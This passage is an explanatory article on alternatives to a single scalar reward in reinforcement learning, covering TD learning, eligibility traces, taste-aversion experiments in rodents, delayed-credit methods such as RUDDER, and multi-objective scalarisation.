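# Vector-valued rewards, general value functions and innate steering signals as alternatives to one scalar reward

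## Reward, value and the problem of assigning credit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over the long run. The reward is normally a scalar, meaning a single number at each step. For AlphaGo, which learned to play Go, the reward was zero at every move until the end of the game, when it was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

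Researchers have proposed several ways to give a learner more than one signal to learn from. A vector-valued reward has a separate component for each objective, such as speed or safety, instead of a single total. General value functions are learned predictions of many signals besides reward. Some theories of the brain hold that innate circuits train particular learned circuits, each with its own signal. These ideas are responses to different objections to the scalar reward, and all of them are described in the vocabulary of the standard theory.

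### Reward and return

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner the agent and everything it cannot change at will its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which is a description of its situation, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. One of their examples is a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical. The state is a list of sensor readings and ingredients, the action sets targets for temperature and stirring rate, and the reward is the rate at which the chemical comes out. States and actions often have many components, as they do here, but Sutton and Barto write that rewards "are always single numbers".

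That choice rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. In practice the single number often combines several aims. A robot arm that moves objects might get +1 for each object it places and a small penalty at every step for jerky motion. By setting the size of the penalty, the designer decides how much smoothness is worth one placed object. Sutton and Barto also warn against rewarding subgoals, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game. The warning matters more when a designer has many signals to choose.

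What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the return. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. An equivalent form is Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

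### Learning to predict the return

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy's value function gives the average return if the agent starts in a given state and follows the policy from then on. In symbols, v(s) = E(Gₜ | Sₜ = s), where E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. Value differs from reward. A strong chess position brings no reward itself, but it has a high value because a win usually follows. The environment supplies the reward, while the agent has to learn the value from experience.

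One way to learn to predict return is to wait for the actual return and then move the prediction toward it. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, introduced methods that use the difference between successive predictions instead. The textbook illustrates the contrast with a drive home. A driver leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a slow truck, the driver expects another 10. The earlier guess now looks 5 minutes too short, and the driver can correct it immediately. A driver who waited for the actual return could correct the guess only on arrival, 23 minutes after leaving the highway, when the error is known to be 8 minutes.

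The formula for this running correction is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

V is the agent's current estimate of the value function. The first two terms make up a revised estimate, based on the reward that has just arrived and the value of the new state, and the last term is the old estimate. The agent then adds a fraction α of the error, the step size, to the old estimate:

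V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + αδₜ

The TD error is one form of prediction error, the difference between what a learner predicted and what happened. When the prediction is about reward, the error is usually called a reward prediction error. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, bursts of dopamine carry this error.

Suppose an agent always walks through a corridor of three rooms, from A to B to C and out, and receives a reward of 10 on leaving C and nothing before. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.5, and the value estimates for all three rooms start at zero. On the first walk, nothing changes until the exit, where the error is 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10. The estimate for C rises by half of that, to 5. On the second walk, the step from B into C brings no reward, but the estimate for C is now 5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the estimate for B rises to 2.25.

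| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After walk 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After walk 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After walk 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| True value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Mathematicians have proved that temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates one guess from another, converges on the right values for a fixed policy, provided that the step size shrinks suitably over time. It also tends to be quick. Sutton and Barto compared it with a method that waits for the actual return, using a five-state random walk, and TD had consistently smaller errors when averaged over 100 runs. They note that nobody had proved that TD must be faster in general.

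### Eligibility traces

In the corridor, knowledge of the reward moves back only one room per walk. An eligibility trace speeds this up by keeping a fading record of recent events, so that a later signal can change what the agent learned about them. In the simplest version, each state has a trace that goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and is then multiplied by γλ at every step, where the trace-decay parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Each TD error now changes the estimates of all recent states in proportion to their traces.

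With λ = 0.8 the traces shrink by a factor of 0.72 per step. When the reward arrives at the end of the first walk, C has a trace of 1, B of 0.72 and A of about 0.52, so the estimates for C, B and A rise to 5, 3.6 and 2.59. With λ = 0 the traces vanish after one step and only C changes, as before. With λ = 1 the estimates become 5, 4.5 and 4.05. These are half the true values, the same result the agent would get by waiting for the actual return and moving each estimate halfway toward it.

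Traces can decay too slowly. On a random walk through 19 states, Sutton and Barto got the smallest errors from intermediate values of λ, and they note that λ = 1 is often the poorest choice in practice. A long trace spreads credit over everything that happened in between, relevant or not, and this problem grows with the delay. If each step lasts a second, a trace that still has half its strength after an hour can lose only about 0.02% per step. By the end of that hour, about 3,600 later moments have stronger traces than the event that mattered. An animal that learns to avoid a food because it fell ill hours after eating has to bridge an even longer gap.

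A trace can peak some time after an event instead of fading steadily from the start. The physiologist A. Harry Klopf, who in the 1970s described the connections between neurons as "eligible" for change, imagined traces that peak at the most common delay between a neuron's activity and its consequences. Sutton and Barto regard their own steadily fading traces as placeholders for something closer to Klopf's idea. A trace with a late peak could give more credit to an event at the right delay than to anything more recent, though a designer or evolution would have to set that delay.

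### Which event, and which part of the learner

Eligibility traces are a tool for temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier event caused an outcome. Someone who cannot sleep faces this problem when wondering whether the cause was the afternoon coffee, the late dinner or the argument before bed.

Structural credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of the learner caused an outcome. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* describes it as dividing the credit for an action among "the many component structures, or internal decisions" that may have contributed. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *Reward Is Not Enough*. Ned is camping in the outback when he hears something scuttle, opens his eyes and sees a spider. The fright ought to make camping less appealing to him. But if the same bad reward also trains the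 circuits that opened his eyes and recognised the spider, he becomes less likely to look when he hears scuttling, and worse at recognising spiders. Knowing exactly when each of these things happened isn't enough to work out which circuits to change.

The terms vary somewhat between fields. *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* (2021), a review of animal learning, uses "structural" for crediting the cue that led to a reward rather than the distractors around it. It adds a contextual problem, crediting cues and actions in the right setting. Byrnes's and Tavakoli's sense, which concerns the parts of the learner itself, matters most for the question of how many signals a learner needs.

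A single reward can solve the structural problem, given enough time. Sutton and Barto describe a team of simple neuron-like units that all receive the same reward. Each unit has only a small influence on that reward, which is hard to detect amid the noise from all the other units. But if every unit keeps varying its output and stores a trace of what it did, it can gradually learn how its own actions correlate with the shared reward. Ronald Williams proved in 1992 that a multilayer network of such units improves its average reward in this way. Backpropagation, the standard training method for neural networks, is considerably faster. It works backwards from an error at the output to calculate how each connection should change.

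*Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) treats TD learning as the standard solution to the temporal problem and backpropagation as the standard solution to the structural one, and notes that problems with delayed causes often need both. Assigning credit is harder in brains, because a synapse can probably use only local information. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) surveys such local learning rules and finds none that matches backpropagation in scale and breadth. The gap is widest for credit across time. Eligibility traces at the synapse are a plausible mechanism for assigning it, but networks trained with them have so far worked only below the scale of ordinary deep-learning benchmarks.

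### Where more signals can enter

In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes compares the kinds of signal a learner might get to the ways a teacher might mark a multiple-choice test. The teacher could write only an overall grade, a grade for each section, or the right answers to the questions the student got wrong. The overall grade corresponds to a scalar reward. Section grades show which sections went badly but leave the student to find out what to do about it, whereas the right answers make that search unnecessary. Byrnes devised the comparison to sort different dopamine signals, and in January 2023 he added a notice that the post "has important errors", mostly in how it mapped the scheme onto brain anatomy. The comparison doesn't depend on that anatomy, because it concerns how much information a signal carries.

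Extra signals can enter through the reward, which then has several components. Byrnes would send each component to the circuit responsible for it. He pictures Han Solo in the gun turret of the Millennium Falcon while Chewbacca flies the ship. If both learn from one shared score, Han will sometimes get a high score for bad shooting because Chewbacca flew well. This noise eventually averages out, but an animal that learns too slowly may get eaten first. A designer who uses a vector-valued reward may instead give all the components to one agent, to make the trade-off between objectives explicit.

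A learner can also make many predictions. The R in the TD error doesn't have to be a reward. If R is instead the current drawn from a robot's battery, the same update learns to predict the future total of that current. The result is a general value function, and the signal whose total it predicts is called its cumulant. Byrnes's test has no exact counterpart for this. The closest would be a student who forecasts the grade for each section and the minutes each will take. The student can eventually check every forecast against what happens, but the results don't change what the student is trying to achieve.

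Finally, separate circuits can each receive their own correct answer. In Byrnes's example, a hardwired circuit in the brainstem can register after a blow to the head that a flinch was due a moment earlier, and train the learned circuit that triggers flinching. This supervisory signal specifies what the learned circuit's output should have been, whereas a reward would only score the result. Adam Marblestone proposed something related in 2016 and returns to it in Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*. On this view, evolution has probably built many specific cost functions (measures of error that learning reduces) to train different parts of the cerebral cortex.

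These are different proposals, and an argument for one need not support another. A robot can learn to predict a thousand sensor readings and still maximise one scalar reward. A shipping company that wants to see how much fuel an hour's delay would save has a reason to keep two reward components separate, but this does not support the idea that particular circuits have innate teachers. Evidence for such teachers would not show that decisions are based on a vector. Byrnes later proposed, in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, that the brain has many predictors, including ones for pain in the arm, goosebumps, the stress hormone cortisol and eating. In his account, one of them still acts as a value function, so that the animal can compare unlike things, such as food and the risk of injury, on a single scale.

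## How animals learn that a food made them ill

A rat that eats poisoned bait may not feel ill until hours later, after it has slept, groomed, explored and heard various noises. Any of these might have been the cause, but rats still tend to link the illness to the food and avoid it, often after a single bad experience. Psychologists call this a conditioned taste aversion, and many people have one to a dish they ate before a stomach upset.

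Taste aversion is a hard test for theories of credit assignment, because the delay between eating and illness is long and the animal gets very little data. It also seems to be evidence for separate reward channels. A scalar reward would convey only that something bad had happened, whereas a signal specific to illness, if the brain has one, could train the animal's food preferences without changing the rest of what it has learned.

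### Tasty water and bright-noisy water

The psychologist John Garcia came across taste aversions while studying the effects of low doses of radiation. According to Domjan's *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (2015), a history of the research by one of its participants, Garcia's rats drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. The chamber's water bottles were plastic instead of glass, so Garcia suspected that the water's taste was the reason. When he flavoured the chamber's water with saccharin, the rats drank far less of it.

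In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling published the experiment that made the subject famous. Thirsty rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also set off a flash of light and a click. Garcia and Koelling then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. Other rats received an electric shock to the feet. After several sessions, Garcia and Koelling tested the cues separately, using either flavoured water without the light and click or unflavoured water with them. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water much more than the water with the light and click, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

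This pattern, which psychologists call a double dissociation, rules out two simple explanations. If rats noticed tastes more than lights and clicks, the shocked rats would have avoided the flavoured water too. If illness were a worse punishment than shock, the ill rats would have avoided both kinds of water more than the shocked rats did. Which cue the rats learned to avoid depended on the kind of harm that followed. Garcia (1981) recalls in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* that several journals rejected the paper. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets and found that shock made rats avoid pellets of a certain size, while illness made them avoid a flavour. Other researchers made the shocks more like illness by changing their place and timing, and got the same result.

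The original experiment had no control groups. Every rat experienced the cues and a punishment together, so nobody could tell how much the rats would have drunk without training. In 1976, Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland raised the further objection that illness might make a rat wary of all tastes for a while, and shock might make it wary of all lights and noises, without the rat connecting a particular cue with a particular harm.

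Domjan and Van Miller found that rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise immediately after a shock but not five minutes later. Rats also avoided unfamiliar saccharin 35 minutes after a lithium injection but not six hours after it.

Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment whose results these effects could not explain. Each rat had one session in which licking a spout produced either a light or the taste of saccharin, followed by a lithium injection to make it ill, a shock or a harmless saline injection. The next day, the rats that had received lithium got a shock and vice versa, so both groups had experienced both punishments, but only one punishment had followed the cue. On the sixth day, rats almost completely avoided the light if it had come before the shock, and the saccharin if it had come before the illness. Rats given the other two pairings showed no sign of learning.

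Adult rats might have learned this bias from experience, since every meal they have eaten involved a taste followed by sensations in the gut. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested five-day-old pups, and later one-day-old pups. Newborn rats can't yet see or hear, so the experimenters used the feel of a cardboard surface instead of a light or a click. Illness made the pups avoid only the taste, and shock made them avoid only the cardboard, so the bias seems to need little experience after birth. However, Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies that test each of two cues with each of two punishments, compared with about three thousand on taste aversion.

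### How long the delay can be

Garcia also found that delays of up to 30 minutes between drinking and illness had little effect on the strength of the aversion. James Smith and David Roll tested much longer delays in 1967, as Spector (2019) describes in *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday*. Their rats drank saccharin for 20 minutes and were X-rayed between half an hour and 12 hours later. Over the next two days, the rats could choose between saccharin and water. Even those irradiated after 12 hours drank somewhat less saccharin than rats given a sham exposure, although the statistical evidence for this was marginal. With sugar instead of saccharin, the longest delay that still produced an aversion was six hours.

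The effect doesn't depend on radiation or poison. Green and Rachlin, in *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, made rats ill by spinning them on a turntable, and the rats avoided saccharin they had drunk as much as nine hours before the spinning. Domjan notes that no one has found learning over delays of four to six hours in any other situation.

Even smell, which contributes much to flavour, can't by itself be linked to an illness that comes much later. Garcia reports that rats learned to avoid an odour if illness followed at once, but that a delay of 30 minutes prevented the learning. If the odour had come with a taste, however, the rats later avoided the odour even without the taste, and did so even when illness had followed two hours after they drank. Taste had a similar effect on what hawks learned by sight. Hawks that fell ill after eating a black mouse refused black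 and white mice alike. If the black mouse had also tasted odd, they backed away from the next black mouse on sight and readily ate white ones.

These results are hard to explain with models in which all the cues present share one prediction error. In such models, a strong cue accounts for most of the outcome, which leaves less error for a weaker cue to learn from. Here the strong cue, taste, made the weaker one more effective. A rat or a hawk can therefore associate illness with more than a fixed set of tastes, because a taste can lead it to associate other features of the food with illness too.

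### Why a fading trace blames the wrong event

Suppose a learner with a scalar reward eats a strange berry. It wakes from a nap three hours later, hears a loud noise just under four hours after eating, and falls ill one minute after the noise. Each time step lasts one second, and the learner's eligibility traces shrink by a constant factor at each step. The table shows what fraction of each event's trace remains when the illness begins.

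| Event | Time before illness | Factor 0.999 | Factor 0.99995 | No decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berry | 4 hours | 0.000055% | 49% | 100% |
| End of nap | 1 hour | 2.7% | 84% | 100% |
| Noise | 1 minute | 94% | 99.7% | 100% |

With a decay factor of 0.999, the berry keeps about 5.5 ten-millionths of its original weight, and the noise gets about 1.7 million times as much of the blame. Slower decay narrows the gap but never reverses it. With no decay, the berry gets the same blame as the noise and some 14,400 other moments. Without traces, the learner would need to repeat the same afternoon about 14,400 times before the berry got any blame.

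These figures assume that the decay comes from the trace parameter λ and that the discount rate γ is 1. If γ were 0.999, an illness worth −100 would count as only −0.00006 at the time of the meal. The learner would have almost no reason to avoid the berry, even if it predicted the illness perfectly.

These errors would average out over enough days, some with noises without illness and others with berries without noises, but a rat usually has only one illness to learn from.

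An obvious repair is to give tastes much longer-lasting traces than other cues. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, tested whether a fading trace explains why aversions weaken as the delay before illness grows. Some rats tasted a new solution half an hour before poisoning, and others tasted it both then and about four hours before poisoning. If the trace simply fades, the later taste should restore it, and the rats that tasted twice should learn at least as strong an aversion. They learned a weaker one in all four versions of the experiment, which used sugar, salt (with shorter delays) and, twice, a milk protein solution. Their aversion was about as weak as that of rats that tasted the solution only at the earlier time.

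Kalat and Rozin concluded that a rat that stays well after a new taste gradually learns that the taste is safe. On this account, the rat still remembers the taste after four hours but has partly reclassified it as safe. They found that drinking a solution once protected against a later aversion to it about as well after three weeks as after one day, so the memory lasts. Familiarity doesn't fully prevent aversions, though. Garcia cites aversions to familiar foods in rats, coyotes, hawks and children.

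Samuel Revusky had proposed a different explanation, in which later events interfere with learning about earlier ones. In his account, rats easily associate illness only with tastes, and a rat tastes few things in an afternoon, so little interferes with learning about the last meal. Kalat and Rozin accepted part of this but noted that it seems to predict learning over unlimited delays when the rat tastes nothing in between. They had found earlier that aversions weaken with delay even without intervening tastes.

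### How nausea reactivates the memory of a flavour

In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) gave mice grape Kool-Aid and, 30 minutes later, injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. The flavour was new to some of the mice, while others had drunk it on each of the previous four days. Two days after the injection, the mice were offered a choice of Kool-Aid or water. Those that had first tasted Kool-Aid on the day of the injection avoided it, while those already familiar with it still preferred it to water.

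To find where the brain represents the flavour, the researchers stained whole brains for a protein that neurons make after being active. They examined separate groups of mice after drinking, during illness and at the later test. At all three stages, one network centred on the amygdala responded more strongly in the mice that drank the new flavour. The amygdala is a region deep in the brain that is important for learning about threats. Its central part also receives signals from CGRP neurons, brainstem cells that respond to illness and are named after a molecule they produce.

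Zimmerman and colleagues could also produce an aversion without lithium. When they used light to activate the CGRP neurons 30 minutes after a drink, the mice learned to avoid a new flavour but not a familiar one. Stimulating only the fibres that run from these neurons to the central amygdala also produced an aversion to a new flavour. Silencing those fibres while mice were ill from lithium weakened the learning but didn't fully block it, probably because CGRP neurons also send signals elsewhere.

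These experiments did not show how a single cell could link two events half an hour apart. Neurons that respond to the flavour might stay active until the illness begins. The illness signal might instead reactivate the same neurons, or activate different neurons that later become part of the memory. Zimmerman and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by recording the same neurons in the central amygdala throughout. The mice drank the new flavour from one port and water from another, then moved to a different chamber for the delay so that the drinking area could not serve as a reminder.

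The new flavour activated 34% of the neurons and water activated 11%. In a separate experiment, a familiar flavour activated 17%. Almost all the neurons, including those that responded to the flavour, became less active once drinking stopped. This rules out persistent firing as the link between the flavour and the later illness. When the researchers stimulated the CGRP neurons half an hour later, the flavour neurons became active again, in time with each burst of stimulation. Neurons that had responded to water, or to neither drink, changed little.

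The pattern of activity across all the neurons also matched. Zimmerman and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to identify from the neural activity whether a mouse was drinking the new flavour, drinking water or doing neither, and it was wrong in only 4 of 720 cases. During the CGRP stimulation, when the mice were drinking nothing, the classifier repeatedly detected the flavour but rarely detected water.

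The next day, the flavour neurons that had responded most strongly to the stimulation also responded more strongly to the flavour. New neurons did not appear to join the memory. When a flavour had no bad consequences, the response to it shrank over the following days until it resembled the response to water. This fits Kalat and Rozin's idea that animals learn that a taste is safe, though the change took days rather than hours.

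Illness caused by lithium reactivated the flavour neurons, just as the artificial stimulation did. When the researchers destroyed the CGRP neurons, illness no longer preferentially reactivated the flavour neurons, and the mice learned less well. The CGRP neurons therefore matter for both reactivation and learning, but it is harder to show that the reactivation causes the learning, because destroying these neurons also removes other effects of the illness signal.

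The flavour neurons don't fire for long enough to bridge the half hour before the illness, as the neuroscientist Timothy Behrens points out in The Transmitter's *'It must be something I ate' is hard-wired into the brain*, so something must still mark the right neurons during that gap. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest a chemical mark. They found that a new flavour raised the activity of an enzyme called protein kinase A in the central amygdala, while a familiar flavour had little effect. The enzyme stayed active for tens of seconds, and its later effects, which could make the neurons easier to excite, presumably last much longer. That would be an eligibility trace that only new flavours leave, but nobody has yet shown that it lasts until the illness. The experiments also used a delay of 30 minutes, far shorter than the 6 to 12 hours over which rats can learn, and did not test whether animals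 can link illness to just one of several new flavours.

*Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* (Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues, October 2025) complicated the account of what CGRP neurons do. The researchers recorded individual cells while mice drank a liquid food and then received lithium chloride. Drinking activated 23% of the cells and lithium activated 43%, but only 4% responded to both. The cells activated by drinking responded to sugar, fat, salt water and artificial sweetener, including drinks that the mice knew well, but hardly at all when the mice licked an empty bottle. These cells seem to respond to swallowing anything.

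Jarvie and colleagues then silenced the CGRP neurons while mice drank a new sweetener, but not during the illness that followed. The mice drank a normal amount the first time but did not develop an aversion. CGRP neurons are therefore needed both when the animal drinks and when it falls ill. Their activity during drinking may tag the flavour neurons in the amygdala for later reactivation. That would fit with Zimmerman's results, but Jarvie and colleagues have not tested it.

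### What a learner with one reward could also have

The animals in these experiments have a signal for illness, can easily link it to only a limited range of things, tend to blame new flavours, and can reactivate the memory of a meal. Some of these features would be just as useful to a learner with a scalar reward.

A bias towards new cues is easy to add. The learner can keep a separate step size for each cue and reduce it as it gains experience with that cue. One illness would then only slightly lower the estimated value of a berry it has eaten a hundred times without harm, but would greatly lower that of a new berry. This requires a record of past experience but no additional reward.

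The selective pairing of cues and punishments is more difficult. In a simple learner with traces, the prediction attached to each cue changes by

Δwᵢ = α δ eᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of cue i in the prediction, eᵢ is the cue's trace, and α and δ are the step size and prediction error as before. Suppose that illness and shock both arrive as a reward of −10 after the same drink. The traces and errors are then identical in the two cases, so the learner must change its weights in the same way. It can't reproduce what Garcia and Koelling's rats did. Giving tastes longer traces or larger step sizes doesn't help, since the learner would then blame the taste more for shock as well.

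The step size has to depend on the cue and the kind of harm together:

Δwᵢ = αᵢₖ δ eᵢ

Here k is the kind of harm. For taste, αᵢₖ would be large when k is illness and close to zero when k is shock, and the reverse would be true for the light and click. A scalar reward doesn't contain k, so the learner has to get it from another source.

A separate channel for illness is one way to supply information about the kind of harm. The channel could be a component of a vector-valued reward, or one of the innate signals that train what Steven Byrnes calls thought assessors. But nausea and pain also feel different, so a learner with a scalar reward could include both sensations in its description of the current state. Its learning rule could then use the sensation to decide which earlier events to assign credit to. Garcia and Koelling's result shows that rats use information about the kind of harm when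 they assign credit, but not that their brains keep separate rewards. A learner could even acquire the step sizes with enough experience, but the results from day-old pups suggest that evolution supplied them to rats.

It is also unclear how specific the illness signal is. The CGRP neurons respond to many kinds of threat, and Jarvie and colleagues cite a proposal that they act as a "general alarm", especially for dangers inside the body. The more kinds of harm activate these neurons, the less their activity indicates which one occurred, and the more the selectivity must come from the circuits that receive the signal. The CGRP neurons may not be the only source of the signal. In *A midbrain circuit for high-fat-food induced conditioned taste aversion*, researchers put male mice off a fatty food by stimulating neurons in the median raphe region, another part of the brainstem, instead of injecting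 lithium.

### Bridging the delay with a single reward

Machine-learning researchers have built learners that connect distant events with one scalar reward. A method called RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues introduced in *RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards* (2019), moves the reward to the event that made it likely. A neural network reads the events of an episode in order and learns to predict the episode's total reward. Whenever an event changes the prediction, RUDDER gives the agent the change as an immediate reward:

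r′ₜ = g(events up to t) − g(events up to t − 1)

Here g is the network's prediction. Suppose a rare berry causes illness worth −10 in 80% of cases. Before the animal eats one, the network predicts a total reward of about 0 for the day. Eating the berry lowers the prediction to −8, a loud noise leaves it there, and the illness lowers it to −10. The animal therefore receives −8 when it eats the berry, nothing for the noise and −2 when it falls ill. If the berry doesn't make it ill that day, it gets the 8 points back later. Moving rewards in this way doesn't change the day's total, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that it doesn't change which policies are best.

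"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" reports that RUDDER was much faster than temporal-difference learning on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. The method also improved a standard algorithm's scores on Atari video games, most clearly in games where rewards come late.

Other methods rely on memory and come closer to what happens in the mouse. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, built an agent that stores what it sees and consults these memories when acting. When the agent draws strongly on a memory, the method adds the value of the present situation to the reward at the remembered moment. In one task, the agent could pick up a key, then spent about half a minute collecting apples before reaching a door that the key would open for a reward. Agents that sent value back in this way learned to take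 the key, while agents with the same memory but without this step did not. In the mouse, the outcome brings the memory back, whereas this agent retrieves a memory because it is useful for the task.

The agent in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) learns directly how much each past state contributes to a later reward, however long the gap. On the Atari game Skiing, which penalizes missed gates only at the end, it learned 25 times faster than the best published agent.

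Researchers have since tried to make such methods need less data and to apply them to language models. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) replaces the prediction network with a comparison between a few successful demonstrations. Its agent occasionally mined a diamond in the video game Minecraft. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) spreads the single score for a language model's answer over its words, according to the scoring model's attention weights. Much cruder methods can also work with enough data. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, was trained with a method that gives every part of an answer the same credit.

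A good memory is not enough to link a reward to the action that earned it. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested agents based on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The agents could use information from 1,500 steps earlier, but the transformers did not make them any better at working out which distant action had earned a reward.

These methods show that a learner doesn't need a separate channel to bridge a delay, but they generally need many episodes or some successful examples to learn which event matters. After a single illness, RUDDER's network would have no basis for attributing the illness to the berry rather than the nap or the noise. An agent that recalled its whole afternoon would face the same problem. Information about the kind of harm, combined with an innate bias about its likely causes, narrows the choice immediately,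 but it doesn't preserve the memory of the meal until the illness begins.

Day-old rats already connect illness with taste and not with texture, but they can't yet learn that connection over a long delay. Domjan and Graeme Gemberling gave day-old pups saccharin and injected lithium either immediately, 30 minutes later or 90 minutes later. Only the immediate injection produced an aversion. Domjan and his colleagues found that the ability to learn over long delays develops as rats grow, on the same timetable as other forms of working memory.

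## Vector-valued rewards, and when one number can replace them

A vector-valued reward can represent illness and shock separately, for instance as (−10, 0) and (0, −10). Unlike a single number, though, a vector-valued reward alone doesn't always determine which policy the agent should follow, because one policy may do better on the first component and another on the second.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies such trade-offs. Researchers disagree about whether the separate components are ever necessary or whether a well-chosen single number could always replace them.

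### Vector returns and Pareto dominance

The usual model of an agent and its environment is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on anything that happened earlier. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, define the multi-objective version as a list of six things:

M = (S, A, p, **r**, μ, γ)

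S and A are the sets of possible states and actions, p gives the probability of each next state, μ gives the probability of each starting state, and γ is the discount rate. The ordinary model has all of these too, but here **r** gives a list of m numbers for each state and action, one per objective, instead of a single number.

The agent adds up each component separately, so the return is also a vector:

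**G** = **R**₁ + γ**R**₂ + γ²**R**₃ + …

The value of a policy is the average of this vector, **v** = E(**G**).

Researchers compare vectors using Pareto dominance. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) defines one vector as dominating another if it is at least as good in every component and better in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy's return dominates its own, and the returns of all Pareto optimal policies make up the Pareto front.

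For example, a taxi might serve the north and south of a city, with a separate reward component for the passengers it carries in each. Policy A works only in the north and returns (10, 0) per shift. Policy B works only in the south and returns (0, 10). Policy C divides its shift between the two, loses time driving across the city, and returns (4, 4). None of the three dominates another. C would dominate a fourth policy that returned (4, 3), so nobody who valued both kinds of passenger would choose the fourth.

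### Weighted sums and the smaller component

To pick one of the three policies, the taxi firm needs a scalarisation, a rule u that turns a vector into a number. The simplest is a weighted sum:

u(**x**) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Policy A then scores 10w₁, B scores 10w₂ and C scores 4w₁ + 4w₂. With equal weights of 0.5, the scores are 5, 5 and 4. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they are 7, 3 and 4. C never scores highest with positive weights, because its score is at most 8 times the larger weight, while A or B always scores 10 times that weight. If C returned (6, 6), equal weights would select it. A weighted sum misses only policies whose returns lie below the straight line between those of A and B, but people may still want one of those policies.

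Suppose the firm wants neither half of the city to go without taxis, and judges a result by its smaller component, u(**x**) = min(x₁, x₂). This scalarisation is nonlinear, and the firm has to decide whether to apply it to each shift and then average the utilities, or to apply it to the average of the shifts. The table includes a fourth option, in which the taxi flips a coin before each shift to choose between A and B.

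| | Average return | Utility of the average | Average utility of the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

If only the average over many shifts matters, the coin flip is best, since each half of the city averages five passengers per shift. If every shift matters, C is best and the coin flip is worthless, because in every shift one half of the city gets no passengers.

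Researchers call the first criterion scalarised expected returns, u(E(**G**)), and the second expected scalarised returns, E(u(**G**)). Mertens and colleagues illustrate the first with a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its average power use and speed. They illustrate the second with a patient who will undergo a treatment only once, and so gains little from a good average over other patients. If u is a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

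A third option is to apply the utility at every step and add up the results. This makes sense when the harm depends on what happens at each step and not just on the total. Being hit hard by a car once is worse than a hundred gentle bumps, even if the total force is the same. It would be a poor choice for the taxi, which can't be in the north and south at once, so the smaller component would be zero at every step.

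Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can need all three. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. The most skilled worker receives about 17.5 units a day from the most toxic task. That is fairly safe for one day, because the model's daily harm rises most steeply at around 25 units. But over a 30-day month it adds up to 525 units, and the monthly harm rises most steeply at around 400. The employer could spread out the monthly dose by sometimes giving the task to the next most skilled worker, but that person would receive a more dangerous 28 units in a day.

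### Learning one policy, or a whole front

A single-policy algorithm takes a known utility function and looks for one policy that maximises it. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) present such an algorithm in *AETDICE*. It handles both criteria and learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour.

The algorithm first goes through the recordings and adds to each state the time and the running total of every reward component. A taxi that has already carried three northern passengers is then in a different state from a taxi at the same junction that has carried none. Next, the algorithm replaces the recorded reward with the change in utility that each action caused:

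r̃ = u(totals after the action) − u(totals before the action)

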